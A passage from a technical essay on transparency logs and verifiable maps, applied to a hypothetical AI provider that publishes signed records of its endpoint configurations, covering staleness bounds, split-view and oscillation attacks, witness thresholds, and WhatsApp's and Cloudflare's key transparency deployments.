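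Very large maps are also slow to build. Google's TrustFabric team, which maintains Trillian, has built maps in batches, recomputing them in a data-processing pipeline rather than updating them after each change. According to Transparency.dev, this works for maps of 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, with a new revision roughly every 30 minutes. Each change has to wait for the next batch. *Verifiable Map for CT Logs* documents a proof of concept that applies this method to certificate logs. The user downloads the log, then builds the map from the copy. The invented provider has only 5,000 labels and can rebuild its whole map in well under a second, so it can set its schedule based on what its auditors can handle.

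An operator could also prove cryptographically that it applied the rule, so that nobody has to repeat the work. *Transparency Dictionaries with Succinct Proofs of Correct Operation*, by Tzialla, Kothapalli and colleagues, presents Verdict, a directory that publishes proofs that it carried out lookups and authorised updates correctly. Anyone can check these proofs efficiently, and Tzialla and colleagues describe the computation needed to produce them as modest. But a proof system is much more complex than an AI provider needs for 200 changes a day, as long as two or three outside groups are willing to run the pseudocode above.

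### The Verifiable Index

Transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index* also puts a map between an input log and an output log, but its map stores positions instead of records, like the index at the back of a book. For `chat` in the seven-entry log, it returns 0, 2 and 5, and the customer fetches those entries from the input log.

The operator runs `MapFn` on every log entry, which returns the hashes of all the labels to which the entry belongs. One entry can belong to any number of labels, so a provider could log a new safety filter once and index it under forty endpoints, although the invented provider writes forty entries instead. The operator collects the positions of the entries for each label, builds a prefix tree and writes its root to the output log together with the checkpoint of the input log. The index has no signed checkpoint of its own because the witnessed output log already commits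 to each state.

A lookup returns a witnessed checkpoint of the output log, the log's newest entry with an inclusion proof, and the list of positions with an inclusion proof in the index. If the operator built the index correctly, the list is complete, so the customer learns that entry 5 is the last one for `chat` without reading the other four. Hutchinson promises cryptographic proof that results are complete in the abstract of the talk *Verifiable Indexes for a More Usable Transparency Ecosystem*, but this depends on somebody having recomputed the index. Anyone with the computing power can do so if they know exactly what `MapFn` does. The project plans to define the function in WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, so that verifiers don't have to reproduce the behavior of a Go program. `MapFn` stays the same for the life of the index.

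The customer, not the operator, applies the versioning rule. In the example above, the last position for `chat` could have been the rejected version 8, so the customer has to read the entries in order. An average endpoint has about 15 entries after a year, totaling roughly 23 kB with their proofs. The list of positions is small, at 8 bytes per position, but the prototype hashes it as a single block, so customers always download all of it, which is 8 kB for an endpoint with 1,000 changes.

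The project has been slow to reach production. An early version of Transparency.dev's documentation calls the index a "20% project" that is not on the near-term roadmap. The September 2025 version still labels it experimental and sets a target of a minimal product that quarter. Transparency.dev's *And that's a wrap!* (2025), a report on a conference held that October, calls the index the key piece still missing for certificate logs. In December 2025, Valsorda expected it to be ready for production before the end of 2026. Go's package site now warns that the newest version of the surrounding module no longer contains the package. The code may have moved, since one milestone was to promote it out of the repository for experiments, but a builder would need to check its location and state before planning around it. There is also a separate Rust implementation, *siglog 0.1.0*, whose version number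 suggests that it is at an early stage too.

The September 2025 prototype keeps its index in memory and would need disk storage to handle something like a certificate log. Memory would be enough for the hypothetical provider, which adds 73,000 entries a year. The provider still has reason to write its own map, because the prototype's code is unstable and its own map would give customers the current record directly.

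### Storing the index roots in the log itself

The second log needs its own witnesses, and customers have to know which ones to trust. *Server Monitoring of Merkle Tree Certificates* (McMillion, 2026) proposes a way to remove this duplication for website certificates. Website owners were originally supposed to download every certificate log and look for certificates they had not requested. As the logs grew to terabytes, owners came to rely on a few search services that nobody audits. McMillion wants those services to build verifiable indexes and submit their roots to the certificate authority, which issues the certificates and keeps the log. The authority periodically adds an *accumulated log entry* that lists the roots and the part of the log that each index covers. The parties that already sign the certificate log then also vouch for the index roots.

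An owner finds the newest of these entries using a counter in every log entry, which records how many accumulated entries the log has so far. If the last entry in a log of 73,000 entries has the counter 8,760, a binary search for the first entry with that counter takes about 17 steps and ends at the newest list of roots. The authority can't hide the list, because the search always goes through the same entries. McMillion considered placing a list at every Xth entry instead, but owners would have had no reliable way to learn X, and an authority could have claimed that X was very large.

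The invented provider could use the same method, with one log, one group of witnesses, and maps by several outside operators listed in the log. But McMillion lets the authority decide whether to add such entries, so an AI provider would have to commit to a schedule for adding them. A website owner also knows that a log root is genuine because browsers accept the certificate that contains it, while customers of an AI endpoint would have to get the list of trusted witnesses some other way. McMillion's text is an individual proposal that expires on 26 October 2026, and it doesn't yet define the exact format of the accumulated entry.

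### A log for every endpoint

In the rival design, a *map of logs*, each label has its own small Merkle log, and the map stores each log's latest root and size. The log for `chat` starts with A, B and C. When the provider moves to D, the provider appends an entry to the log and publishes a new map. A customer gets the log's last entry, a proof of that entry's position, and a proof that the map contains the log's root. The log's size serves as the version number.

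The owner of a label checks that each new state of the label's small log extends the previous one, so nobody has to replay all the changes. The check takes a few hundred bytes and reveals nothing about other labels. This suits private endpoints, because Acme can follow `acme-chat` without anyone publishing a list of customers' changes.

But the owner has to check every revision of the map, as in CONIKS. Otherwise the provider could replace C with a false entry in the eleven o'clock map and restore C by noon. Consistency proofs expose this oscillation attack only if somebody compares the states in between. With hourly maps, each label needs 24 checks a day, and an endpoint that nobody monitors has no protection.

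In a log-derived map, one auditor who replays the change log checks all 5,000 labels, including those that no customer watches, but every auditor can see when each endpoint changes. The provider already publishes the records of its public endpoints, so the log-derived map suits those endpoints better. Private endpoints could have small logs in a separate map, if customers like Acme agree to run the hourly check.

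### Changes that last less than an epoch

Suppose the provider publishes a map every hour. It switches `chat` from C to D at 14:10 and back to C at 14:40, recording both changes if the design has a place for them.

| Design | State published at 15:00 | Record of D |
|---|---|---|
| CONIKS | C | None |
| SEEMless | At most one new version, with C | None |
| Log-derived map | C, with a version number two higher | An entry in the change log |
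| Verifiable Index | Two more positions for `chat` | An entry in the change log |
| Map of logs | Small log with two more entries | An entry in the log for `chat` |

No published map contains D. In all five designs, a customer who looks up `chat` at 14:20 gets C with a valid proof, even though D is answering requests. In the last three designs, an evaluator who returns the next day can still discover D by noticing that the version number, the list of positions or the small log has grown.

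A change log gives stronger evidence than a map of logs. If witnesses sign the change log within seconds, the provider is bound to the entry for D soon after 14:10. With a map of logs, the provider isn't bound to the new entries until the 15:00 map, so it could still drop both at 14:50 unless witnesses also sign each small log as it grows.

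## Checking that the answer is recent and the same for everyone

A proof for `chat` shows which record is newest under one checkpoint, but the provider chooses which checkpoint to send. It can send an old checkpoint that hides a change, or keep two histories and send different customers checkpoints from different histories. In both cases, every signature and proof in the answer can be valid.

### An old checkpoint with nothing wrong in it

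In the first version of Valsorda's keyserver, the command that lists every logged key for an address did not check how old its checkpoint was.

Suppose the operator logs a false key for Alice as entry 1,000 and sends it to Bob with a valid inclusion proof. When Alice runs the command, the operator sends her an old checkpoint that covers only entries 0 to 999. She downloads them all, the root matches, and the false key does not appear. The operator can send her the same checkpoint again next month. If Alice and Bob compare their checkpoints, the consistency proof will succeed, because hers is an earlier state of the same log. A research group that monitors `chat` could miss a new configuration in the same way.

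Valsorda has the command read the times on the witnesses' signatures, because the operator could sign the old root again with today's date. Bob's client accepts the false key only under a checkpoint that witnesses have signed, so those witnesses have seen at least 1,001 entries. After that, an honest witness will not sign a checkpoint of only 1,000 entries with today's date. Alice's command can therefore rule out the old root by rejecting old witness signatures, as long as at least one of her witnesses is honest and also signed for Bob.

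It matters whether a checkpoint's time comes from the witness or from the log. In an early design from Sigsum (2021), a project that builds logs for signed checksums, witnesses signed a checkpoint carrying the log's own timestamp if it was at most 12 hours in the past or future. The developers wanted time to move roughly forward, not a precisely verified timestamp. With a five-minute limit, a log that collected signatures once an hour would need all of them within the first five minutes. But if the only evidence of time is a date that may be 12 hours off, a customer cannot tell an hour-old checkpoint from one that is half a day old.

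### Limits in the IETF protocol

McMillion and Linker's draft lets each log set two limits in milliseconds, `max_behind` and `max_ahead`, on how far the time on the newest log entry may be behind or ahead of the user's clock. The draft prescribes no particular values. The operator signs the log's configuration, which includes both limits, together with the root. The user checks the time when the answer arrives. A log with hourly entries therefore needs a new entry every hour even if no label has changed, or users will start rejecting correct answers.

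Users also check that timestamps never decrease along the log. In the log of 9,000 entries, they compare the timestamps along the frontier. If the provider dated an entry several hours ahead, every later entry would need a timestamp at least as late, and users with accurate clocks would reject them all.

The provider sets these times, so it could add an entry dated 15:00 whose prefix tree leaves out a change that other customers can see. The entry would pass the time check, but the provider would then be maintaining two histories. The age limits therefore work only with a defence against split views.

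### The staleness bound for hourly epochs

Three quantities determine how old a checkpoint the customer has to accept:

- E is the epoch length, here 60 minutes.
- D is the publication delay, the time needed to sign a checkpoint, collect witness signatures and make it available. Assume 2 minutes.
- c is the largest clock error between the provider and the customer, in either direction. Assume 1 minute.

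The provider takes a snapshot at 14:00 and publishes it at 14:02. The next snapshot, from 15:00, becomes available at 15:02. Until then, an honest provider can only send the 14:00 checkpoint, which is 62 minutes old at the end. If the customer's clock is a minute fast, it looks 63 minutes old. The customer therefore has to accept

```
oldest accepted age = E + D + c = 63 minutes
```

A dishonest provider can hold back the 15:00 checkpoint and keep sending the old one. If the customer's clock is a minute slow, it shows 15:03 when the true time is 15:04, and the old checkpoint still passes. If `chat` changed immediately after the 14:00 snapshot, the answer has been out of date for 64 minutes:

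```
staleness bound = oldest accepted age + c = E + D + 2c = 64 minutes
```

In the IETF protocol, this provider would set `max_behind` to 3,780,000 and `max_ahead` to 60,000. It might want a larger value of `max_behind`, so that one failed publication does not cause every customer to reject its answers. That tolerance adds a whole epoch:

| Epoch length | Oldest accepted age | Staleness bound | Bound if one epoch may fail |
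|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 13 minutes | 14 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1 hour | 63 minutes | 64 minutes | 124 minutes |
| 1 day | 24 hours 3 minutes | 24 hours 4 minutes | 48 hours 4 minutes |

A customer's cache can keep a record past the age limit even when the provider behaves correctly. If a program looks up `chat` at 15:01, receives the 14:00 checkpoint and keeps the result for an hour, it ends up using a two-hour-old record. It should discard the result at 15:03, when the checkpoint reaches its age limit.

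When a map is derived from a change log, customers can reduce the bound by also reading the log's newest entries. If the provider issues a log checkpoint every ten minutes, the first row of the table applies, even though the map is still updated hourly.

The bound covers only changes that the provider records. If the provider switches the servers without recording the change, even a newly published checkpoint is wrong, so limiting the checkpoint's age doesn't help.

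### Publishing before serving, and records that expire

When a change is planned, the provider can avoid stale answers by publishing the new record before using it. Valsorda's server does this with keys. It adds the new key to the log, waits for a checkpoint that covers the entry, and only then stores the key in the database it uses to answer lookups.

Before switching an endpoint to a new configuration, the provider also has to wait until customers stop accepting the old checkpoint. Suppose it decides at 14:20 to replace configuration D with E. It adds a record that lists both, which enters the 15:00 snapshot. By 15:04, no customer accepts the 14:00 checkpoint, so the first server can switch at 15:05. From then on, every answer that passes the checks lists E.

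A planned change has to wait up to 64 minutes, which is too long when a faulty update needs an immediate rollback. The provider can keep the previous configuration in the record as a fallback with a share of 0, so that a rollback can start without a new record.

Customers cannot see when the provider switches a server, so they rely on the provider to keep to this order. A keyserver's clients can enforce the order because they receive the key itself and refuse it if it comes without a proof. An endpoint's customers receive only the model's output, which does not identify the configuration that produced it.

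Another fix is to put an expiry time in each record. The provider promises not to change `chat` before that time, so a stored copy stays current until then, and customers stop relying on it afterwards. However, the provider has to renew every record, even those that have not changed. With daily expiry, the invented provider would write 5,000 renewals a day on top of its 200 changes, and its log would grow by about 1.9 million entries a year instead of 73,000. If its publishing system failed for a day, all 5,000 records would expire.

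An age limit on the checkpoint covers all the labels with 24 signatures a day. Expiry times make more sense for a few endpoints that the provider wants to keep unchanged, such as a dated snapshot during a two-week safety evaluation. If a new version appears before the promised date, the evaluator has signed evidence that the provider broke its promise. The IETF design has no equivalent. According to McMillion, an operator can let old versions of a label expire, but the newest version never expires.

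### Two histories of one endpoint

To create a split view, the provider maintains two logs that are identical up to some entry. In one log, version 7 of `chat` is D with the new safety filter. In the other, version 7 is D without the filter. A research group receives checkpoints from the first log and Acme receives them from the second. Both logs grow every hour and have recently dated checkpoints, and each customer's consistency proofs link every new checkpoint to the previous one.

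The provider has to keep the two logs separate for as long as both customers keep returning. This gives the customers plenty of time to discover that their logs differ, but neither can do so alone. According to McMillion, they need a trusted third party, an anonymous connection to the provider, or contact with each other.

### One history that changes back and forth

A provider can carry out an oscillation attack while showing everyone the same history. Suppose it puts configuration B under `chat` in the maps of even-numbered hours and C in those of odd-numbered hours. Everyone who asks at the same time receives the same checkpoint. A research group that checks `chat` every morning at half past nine always sees C, because a day has an even number of hours and so the check always falls in an odd-numbered one. Customers who look up `chat` between ten and eleven receive B with a valid proof.

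If the group checked once a day at a random hour, it would have an even chance of seeing B each time, and a 99% chance of seeing it at least once in a week. Daily checks would therefore help against a provider that keeps switching, but they would have only a 1 in 24 chance of catching a switch that lasted a single hour.

A long age limit makes the attack easier. If monitors accept checkpoints up to 123 minutes old, to allow for one failed epoch, the provider can show them only checkpoints from odd hours. They will accept the 15:00 checkpoint until the 17:00 one is available, so the provider never has to show them the 16:00 map. With a limit of 63 minutes, the provider has to show the 16:00 map or refuse to answer for most of the hour.

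Malvai, Falzon and colleagues give the property that rules out such attacks in a 2026 survey of *authenticated dictionaries*, the general term for verifiable maps and similar structures. (The title of the survey, *SoK*, begins like that of the 2023 survey of transparency logs, but it is a different work.) They call the property *history binding*. It assumes that everyone has the same checkpoint for each epoch. Alice checks the history of a label and so learns its value in every epoch from t₁ to tₙ. Bob looks up the same label in one of those epochs. Then:

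```
if    Alice's history proof passes and gives value v for epoch t
and   Bob's lookup proof passes and gives value w for epoch t
then  v = w
```

In the example, customers could verify B in the even hours, so a monitor with a valid history of `chat` would have to see B in those hours. History binding extends *value binding*, which requires two lookups against the same checkpoint to agree. A prefix tree already provides value binding. The survey traces history binding to the soundness property that Chase and colleagues defined for SEEMless.

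| Design | How a monitor learns the history of `chat` | Does it meet history binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain map | Separate lookups, with nothing to link the maps | No |
| CONIKS | One lookup in every epoch, linked by the chain of checkpoints | Yes, for the epochs it has checked |
| SEEMless, Parakeet | One history proof | Yes, if auditors or witnesses have checked every update |
| IETF protocol | Ladders at distinguished log entries | Yes, once the required monitoring or auditing has covered the epoch |
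| Log-derived map | Entries in the change log | Yes, if somebody has replayed the log for every map |
| Map of logs | The label's own small log | Yes, if somebody has checked every new state of that log |

The survey marks CONIKS's history check as "naive", but the same method would give history binding to any map whose provider includes a hash of each checkpoint in the next.

History binding does not guarantee that a record is true or that a lookup returns the newest one. Malvai, Falzon and colleagues also define a stronger property, *read-write consistency*, under which a lookup must return the result of a properly monitored update. It requires each writer to manage a secret key. Acme could manage a key for `acme-chat` and sign every record with it. For `chat`, the writer is the provider, so the key would be held by the party whose claims the customer wanted to check.

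### Comparing checkpoints with others

The simplest way to detect a split view is *gossip*, in which users compare the checkpoints they have seen. Two users rarely ask at the same moment, so McMillion and Linker have them compare the log's root at recent distinguished entries. Suppose Acme knows the roots at entries 8975 and 8991, and the research group, which asked some hours later, knows those at 8991 and 9007. Their roots at 8991 must match. If the lists have no root in common, the check fails. Their draft recommends that each list contain at least two roots, to allow for clocks that disagree, and no more than ten.

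Users can compare roots directly, for example by scanning a QR code. This works only if every user is connected to every other through a chain of such comparisons. Otherwise, the provider can show each isolated group a different history. Customers of an AI provider seldom have reason to contact each other, so most would be isolated. A few research groups could publish the roots they see on their own websites, so that other customers could compare them with their own.

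A customer can also request the roots over an anonymous connection and compare them with those it received under its own account. If the provider is deceiving that customer but cannot tell who is asking, it will probably send roots that don't match. API requests normally identify the customer, so the invented provider would have to offer the roots without a login. It could still require a login for lookups of private endpoints, since the comparison needs only the roots.

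Someone who knows that two histories exist still doesn't know what the provider did with them. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) examines this problem with Tamarin, a program that searches formal models of protocols for attacks. When browsers pass tree heads (the certificate logs' checkpoints) to a monitor, the monitor can identify a log that shows different histories. The monitor cannot tell whether a certificate authority issued a false certificate, because a tree head does not contain the certificate itself. A dishonest log can also hide a genuine certificate and cause a false alarm.

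If Acme sends the research group only its root, the group can likewise prove that the provider signed two histories, but not which record Acme received. Acme should therefore send the whole answer, including the record and its proof. In a similar scheme called SCT auditing, Chrome users who opt in submit a random selection of the certificates they have seen. Treitz calculates that if clients report a share p of what they see, they catch at least one of n false certificates with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If customers forwarded 1% of their lookups and the provider gave 300 false answers, there would be a 95% chance that somebody forwarded at least one of them. Forwarding lookups also reduces privacy, since each report reveals which endpoint the customer uses.

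### Auditors and public bulletin boards

An outside auditor can sign the provider's checkpoints so that customers don't have to compare them themselves, as Cloudflare does for WhatsApp. Customers then trust the auditor not to sign two different histories. If the IETF design allows the auditor to lag two hours behind the log, a record added in the last two hours may not have been audited yet, even though the answer is fresh.

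This matters most for programs that keep no data between jobs, because they cannot check later whether a record has disappeared. McMillion suggests that such programs could ignore versions newer than the auditor's permitted lag. For `chat`, that would mean ignoring the last two hours of changes, which makes the lookup much less useful for finding out what is running now. McMillion's other suggestion, having a third party run the log, avoids this delay.

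Several auditors would be safer than one, but paying them is hard. Malvai, Falzon and colleagues note that audits almost never find misbehavior, so it is hard to tell an auditor who does the work from one who doesn't. For the invented provider, at least, replaying 200 changes a day takes an auditor almost no time.

The provider could also write each root to a *public bulletin board*, where everyone reads the same data. Some designs use a blockchain for this. With hourly epochs, the invented provider would make 8,760 transactions a year. If the chain needed 15 minutes to make a transaction final, D would rise from 2 to 17 minutes and the staleness bound would rise to 79 minutes. Customers would also have to verify the chain themselves, because a company that reads it for them could lie about its content. The *SoK* survey describes a stronger variant, in which a program on the blockchain enforces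 the directory's update rules.

Existing certificate logs can serve as a cheaper bulletin board. The email provider Proton puts the root of its key directory into a website certificate, which the issuer submits to certificate logs. Monitors can see the root there, but the logs can take 24 hours to add a certificate, so monitors might discover a split view only a day later, too late to protect an hourly lookup.

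### How many witnesses a customer and a monitor need

Suppose ten witnesses sign the invented provider's checkpoints, and customers accept any three signatures. A monitor that also accepts three could see a different log from the customers, because the provider could send one log to witnesses 1 to 3 and another to witnesses 4 to 6 without any witness seeing a conflict.

At least one witness must sign both the customer's checkpoint and the monitor's. If there are ten witnesses and the customer requires three signatures, the monitor must require eight, because three plus eight is more than ten. An honest witness signs both checkpoints only if the larger log extends the smaller. In general, with N witnesses and a customer who requires n signatures, the monitor must require N − n + 1.

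Treitz applies the same arithmetic to browsers, which accept a certificate with promises from two of the seven or eight logs they trust. An attacker needs only two dishonest logs, so users depend on six or seven of the logs being honest, or at least not working together.

With three and eight signatures, the overlap may consist of a single witness. If that witness is dishonest, it can sign both histories, and the split succeeds. To tolerate f dishonest witnesses, the overlap must contain at least f + 1:

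| Customer needs | Monitor needs | Smallest overlap | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Witnesses that can be offline (customer / monitor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 7 / 2 |
| 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 | 2 | 7 / 0 |
| 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 / 4 |
| 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 / 3 |

If the customer's threshold stays at three, no monitor can protect them against three dishonest witnesses, because those three can sign a history that nobody else sees. The third row is the simple majority that the IETF documents require when several third parties sign together. The last row is Parakeet's rule of 2f + 1 signatures from 3f + 1 witnesses, with f = 3.

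The monitor also has to check when its eight signatures were made. If they date from yesterday, the witness in the overlap may have since signed today's checkpoint for a customer, and the monitor's log will lack the newest entries. If the oldest of the eight is from 16:00, the monitor's log contains every entry that a customer could have accepted before 16:00, provided that the witness in the overlap is honest.

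All this assumes a single list of witnesses. If another group of customers uses a second list of ten, the monitor needs eight signatures from each list. The provider could avoid this by publishing one list and building it into the customers' software, but customers should then check who controls the ten witnesses, because ten controlled by one company would count as one.

### Fortress: users as each other's witnesses

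*Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) replaces outside witnesses with the contacts that users of a messaging service already have. In every epoch, the server sends each user a signed root. Each user signs the root they received, and the server forwards this signature to the user's contacts and to those contacts' own contacts. The server can block a signature but cannot forge it. A missing signature prompts the recipient to check with a direct contact through a channel the server does not control, for example in person.

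The difficult case is a user who loses a phone and needs a new signing key. If the server distributed the new key unchecked, it could substitute its own and then sign false messages in the user's name. In Fortress, the user's direct contacts therefore accept a new key only after a majority of the user's other contacts have confirmed it through their signed roots. The user also meets one contact to recover the current state. In an honest system, this one meeting per lost device is the only communication needed outside the server.

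Kucherenko and colleagues prove that in every epoch either all users arrive at the same root or at least one honest user holds proof of misbehavior that anyone can check. They also prove that users cannot fabricate such proof against an honest server. The results depend on strong assumptions:

- The network of contacts is connected and never changes, and each user has the same number of direct contacts.
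- All users are always online and move through the epochs in step.
- Everyone starts with the correct keys of their contacts and their contacts' contacts.
- No honest user replaces a key twice within five epochs.
- An attacker compromises at most one user in any neighbourhood and learns that user's secrets, but the device continues to follow the protocol.
- Nobody can intercept or imitate the contact outside the server.

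Kucherenko and colleagues state that the protocol is not immediately deployable and present it as a first demonstration that such a system is possible. It fits AI endpoints poorly because customers have no contact lists and many of their programs run for only a few minutes. Users also wait several epochs before they rely on a root, so hourly epochs would add hours to the staleness bound. Ten evaluators with permanent servers could probably meet the protocol's assumptions, but they could sign the provider's checkpoints as ordinary witnesses with much less effort.

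A related proposal, Consistency-or-Die, picks a random committee of users to sign each state. Kucherenko and colleagues object that it needs an outside identity provider to vouch for the users, because otherwise the server could invent them. An AI company could easily create thousands of customer accounts, so a random committee of its customers would be no safeguard unless an outside provider vouched for them.

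### What a failed check proves

A customer's software should distinguish failures that prove misbehavior from those with innocent explanations:

| What fails | What the customer can conclude | Evidence for others |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint's signature is invalid | The data changed on the way, or the customer has the wrong key | None |
| The checkpoint is too old | The provider is withholding updates, its publishing has stopped, a cache interfered, or the customer's clock is wrong | None |
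| Too few witnesses have signed | Witnesses are offline, never received the checkpoint or refused to sign it | None yet, but witnesses can show what they last signed |
| The consistency proof is missing or wrong | The provider rewrote the log or failed to produce a correct proof | Two signed checkpoints, which anyone with the full log can test |
| Two signed checkpoints have the same log size and different roots | The provider, or somebody with its signing key, signed two histories | Conclusive |
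| The version of `chat` is lower than before | In a log-derived map, the provider broke the mapping rule or used an older log checkpoint | Conclusive if replaying the log gives a different map root |

After any of the first three failures, the customer should treat the configuration as unknown. It can check its clock, try another network connection or ask a witness for the newest checkpoint it has signed. A single old checkpoint does not prove misconduct by the provider, because the customer cannot show that it asked for a newer one and did not receive it. If the failure continues for several epochs and other customers see current checkpoints, withholding becomes the more likely explanation.

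For the other three, the customer should save both signed checkpoints and every proof before trying again. Two different roots for the same log size are enough for McMillion's "non-repudiable proof", which the customer can publish without anyone needing to trust them. The proof doesn't show which history is true or whether the provider acted on purpose. Malvai, Falzon and colleagues warn that bugs and random bit flips can damage an honest operator's log, and they found no work on how a provider should recover when verification fails.

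McMillion generally advises moving quickly to a new log. The provider gives customers the old log's final size and root through a trustworthy channel, and copies the newest version of every label into the new log. Customers finish monitoring the old log up to that size, and label owners check that the copies are correct. The `chat` endpoint has no outside owner to check its copies, so a research group would have to compare all the public records in the two logs. The provider should keep the old log online long enough for these checks, because without it nobody could establish what went wrong.

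## What Google, Apple and WhatsApp have deployed

Google, WhatsApp and Apple have each built a public-key directory that returns a proof with each answer. Google abandoned its version, but WhatsApp and Apple still run theirs. Much of their engineering is for a scale far larger than an AI provider with 5,000 endpoint labels would need, so the provider can learn more from their choices about auditors, outages and failed checks.

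### Google's general-purpose map

Google's *Security Through Transparency* (2017) introduced Key Transparency, a directory that any application could use to find the right public key for a person. Google's engineers combined ideas from Certificate Transparency (the public logs of website certificates) and CONIKS, aiming for a system that could grow to internet size and work even if users didn't trust the servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Key Transparency Tries to Succeed Where PGP Failed* described the release as an open-source prototype.

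Google's instructions for running Key Transparency locally start eight programs in separate containers, including a monitor, a sequencer, and a map server and log signer from Trillian, Google's software for verifiable data structures. Trillian's map mode was experimental.

According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Google created the project's repository in June 2015 and last changed it in July 2021, and the repository is now archived. According to Apple's *Advancing iMessage security*, WhatsApp was the first to deploy key transparency for messaging. If that is right, no messaging service had put Google's prototype into use by 2023.

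Trillian has also removed its map mode. Trillian's *batchmap* (2026), the documentation of its replacement, attributes the removal to the work of checking frequent map revisions and to performance problems with large maps stored in a database. The replacement, which builds maps in batches, can change a label's value but can't delete the label, so an operator has to mark a removed label with a special value, as the invented provider does for withdrawn endpoints.

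According to Go's package site, the newest version of the module no longer contains the replacement either. Google's *Trillian* page now describes only the log mode. Google has put the whole package into maintenance and directs new operators to its newer log software, Tessera. Anyone who wants a map today has to find other software or write their own.

Neither reason for the deletion would be a problem for the hypothetical provider. Even if it published a new map after every change, auditors would have only 200 revisions a day to check, with roughly 14 new hashes each.

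### WhatsApp's directory of phone numbers

WhatsApp announced its directory in April 2023 and described it that August in its *Key Transparency Overview*. The directory maps a user's phone number to the public identity key of their primary device, the phone on which they registered the account. It covers every account, even if the user never checks a key.

When someone registers, WhatsApp's server stores the new key and puts a copy in a *publish queue*. Every five minutes, a separate service empties the queue, adds the changes to a prefix tree and signs the new root. The design follows SEEMless, with ideas from Parakeet. WhatsApp computes a leaf's position from the phone number, the version number and a flag for whether the key is the latest or a previous one, so it uses one tree where SEEMless uses two.

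The check starts when a user opens a contact's information page or the page about encryption. The app sends the contact's phone number and the key it already holds, along with the user's own number and key. The user then sees one of three results:

- The check succeeds if the key matches the directory, for both the contact and the user.
- It is pending if either person changed keys recently and the change is still in the queue. The app should try again later.
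- It fails if enough time has passed and the key still doesn't match or has no entry. The app then leaves the user to compare codes with the contact by hand.

The server decides whether to answer "pending", so a dishonest server could use that answer to delay a failure. An AI provider that publishes a record before it switches any server doesn't need the "pending" state. If a lookup of `chat` returned "pending", a customer would have reason to treat the configuration as unknown.

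A bigger weakness in the 2023 version was that WhatsApp had not yet enabled history checks in its apps, though it planned to. In SEEMless, these checks stop the provider from proving that two different versions are both current. Without them, Alice's app would notice an oscillation attack on her key only if she opened one of those pages while the false key was in place.

WhatsApp also needed a way to delete data from a directory that can only grow. When a user deletes their account, the server overwrites the stored data with a constant, called a *tombstone*, but leaves the original data's hash in the tree. Clients accept that hash without recomputing it, but they check that every entry older than a tombstone is a tombstone too. If Acme ended its contract and wanted its records removed, the invented provider could do much the same by deleting the records and their salts and keeping the commitments.

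In August 2023, Meta hired the security firm NCC Group to review the code library behind the directory. Three consultants spent 20 person-days on the review over two weeks, according to *Public Report* (Bakos Lang, 2023). They retested a few weeks later and confirmed that Meta had fixed everything they found. The issues were in release 0.9.0, and release 0.11.0 contains the fixes, according to the library's repository, *akd* (Au, Chernyak and colleagues). The review did not cover how WhatsApp's servers and apps use the library.

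In November 2025, Meta extended the system to one-on-one chats in Messenger. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports a new epoch about every two minutes, with hundreds of thousands of new keys in each. Messenger records a key for every device a person has logged in on, and its directory holds billions of entries. The invented provider would take almost three years to make 200,000 changes, a number Messenger's directory can receive in a single epoch.

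### What Cloudflare checks

For every epoch, WhatsApp publishes a proof that the directory has only grown. Anyone can download the proofs, and a storage setting prevents them from being changed or deleted for five years. In September 2024, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began checking them routinely. Meunier and Galicer's *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* describes the auditor as two services.

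The *timestamping service* makes sure that each epoch has only one root. WhatsApp sends it a line with the epoch's number, the previous root and the new root:

```
489193 / previous root / new root
```

The service checks that the epoch numbers are consecutive and that the new root has not appeared before, then signs the epoch along with the time it arrived. It keeps a separate storage object for each epoch for a month so that WhatsApp can resubmit an epoch after an outage.

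The *tree validation service* checks the proof itself, which takes much more computation. It copies the epoch's updates to Cloudflare's own storage and rebuilds the affected part of the tree in a container. This happens later, so Cloudflare can sign a root before checking the update behind it. *Auditing Key Transparency*, a talk by Galicer, Lewi and Meunier at the Real World Crypto conference in March 2025, describes the arrangement as two signatures in the same format under different keys, one from a witness during publication and the other from a monitor afterwards.

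For an AI endpoint, the first signature would be worth getting within seconds because it limits split views. The second could come minutes later, and a customer that stores its checkpoints could collect it then. A program that runs for thirty seconds would usually have only the first.

Cloudflare sees only hashes, not phone numbers or public keys, so it can't tell a false key from a real one. It also runs its check with code from Meta's library. A mistake in that code could get past both companies, which is an argument for a second auditor with its own software.

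Cloudflare accepts an epoch only if its root has not appeared before, according to the service's documentation, *Key Transparency Auditor*. A small directory could break this rule. If the invented provider's engineers make no changes between midnight and one o'clock, a map without timestamps has the same root at both times, and Cloudflare would reject the second epoch. The provider could avoid this by submitting the root of its map checkpoint log, which changes with every hourly entry even if the map does not.

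Anyone can check Cloudflare's signatures on a public website or with the command-line tool `plexi`, which can also verify the proofs on the user's own computer. Meunier and Galicer show the tool's output for epoch 489,193, which Cloudflare signed on 23 September 2024. At one epoch every five minutes, WhatsApp would have needed more than four and a half years to reach that number, so either it was publishing much faster by then or its count had started well above zero.

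### Epochs that stopped

By the time of the 2025 talk, WhatsApp was scheduled to publish a new epoch every 30 seconds. Galicer and colleagues report incidents in which the log published no new epochs for a time, while updates kept arriving. When publication resumed, the backlog made the proofs six times larger, which exceeded the capacity Cloudflare had initially set aside. Checking took longer until the backlog cleared.

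If a signature is lost in an outage, the auditor can't easily reproduce it, because each signature includes the time at which Cloudflare made it. As of March 2025, neither the log nor the auditor had suffered data corruption. The later launch on Messenger used what WhatsApp had learned over two years. Meta says it made its infrastructure more resilient to temporary outages and improved recovery after long delays in adding keys.

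The same kind of failure would affect the invented provider's customers more than its auditor. Even after a day without publishing, the proof for the backlog would be only about 100 kilobytes, so the auditor would hardly notice. But customers' software would begin rejecting every answer after 63 minutes, when the last checkpoint reached the age limit. The provider should therefore work on adding a second machine that can publish and keeping witnesses online, rather than on faster proofs.

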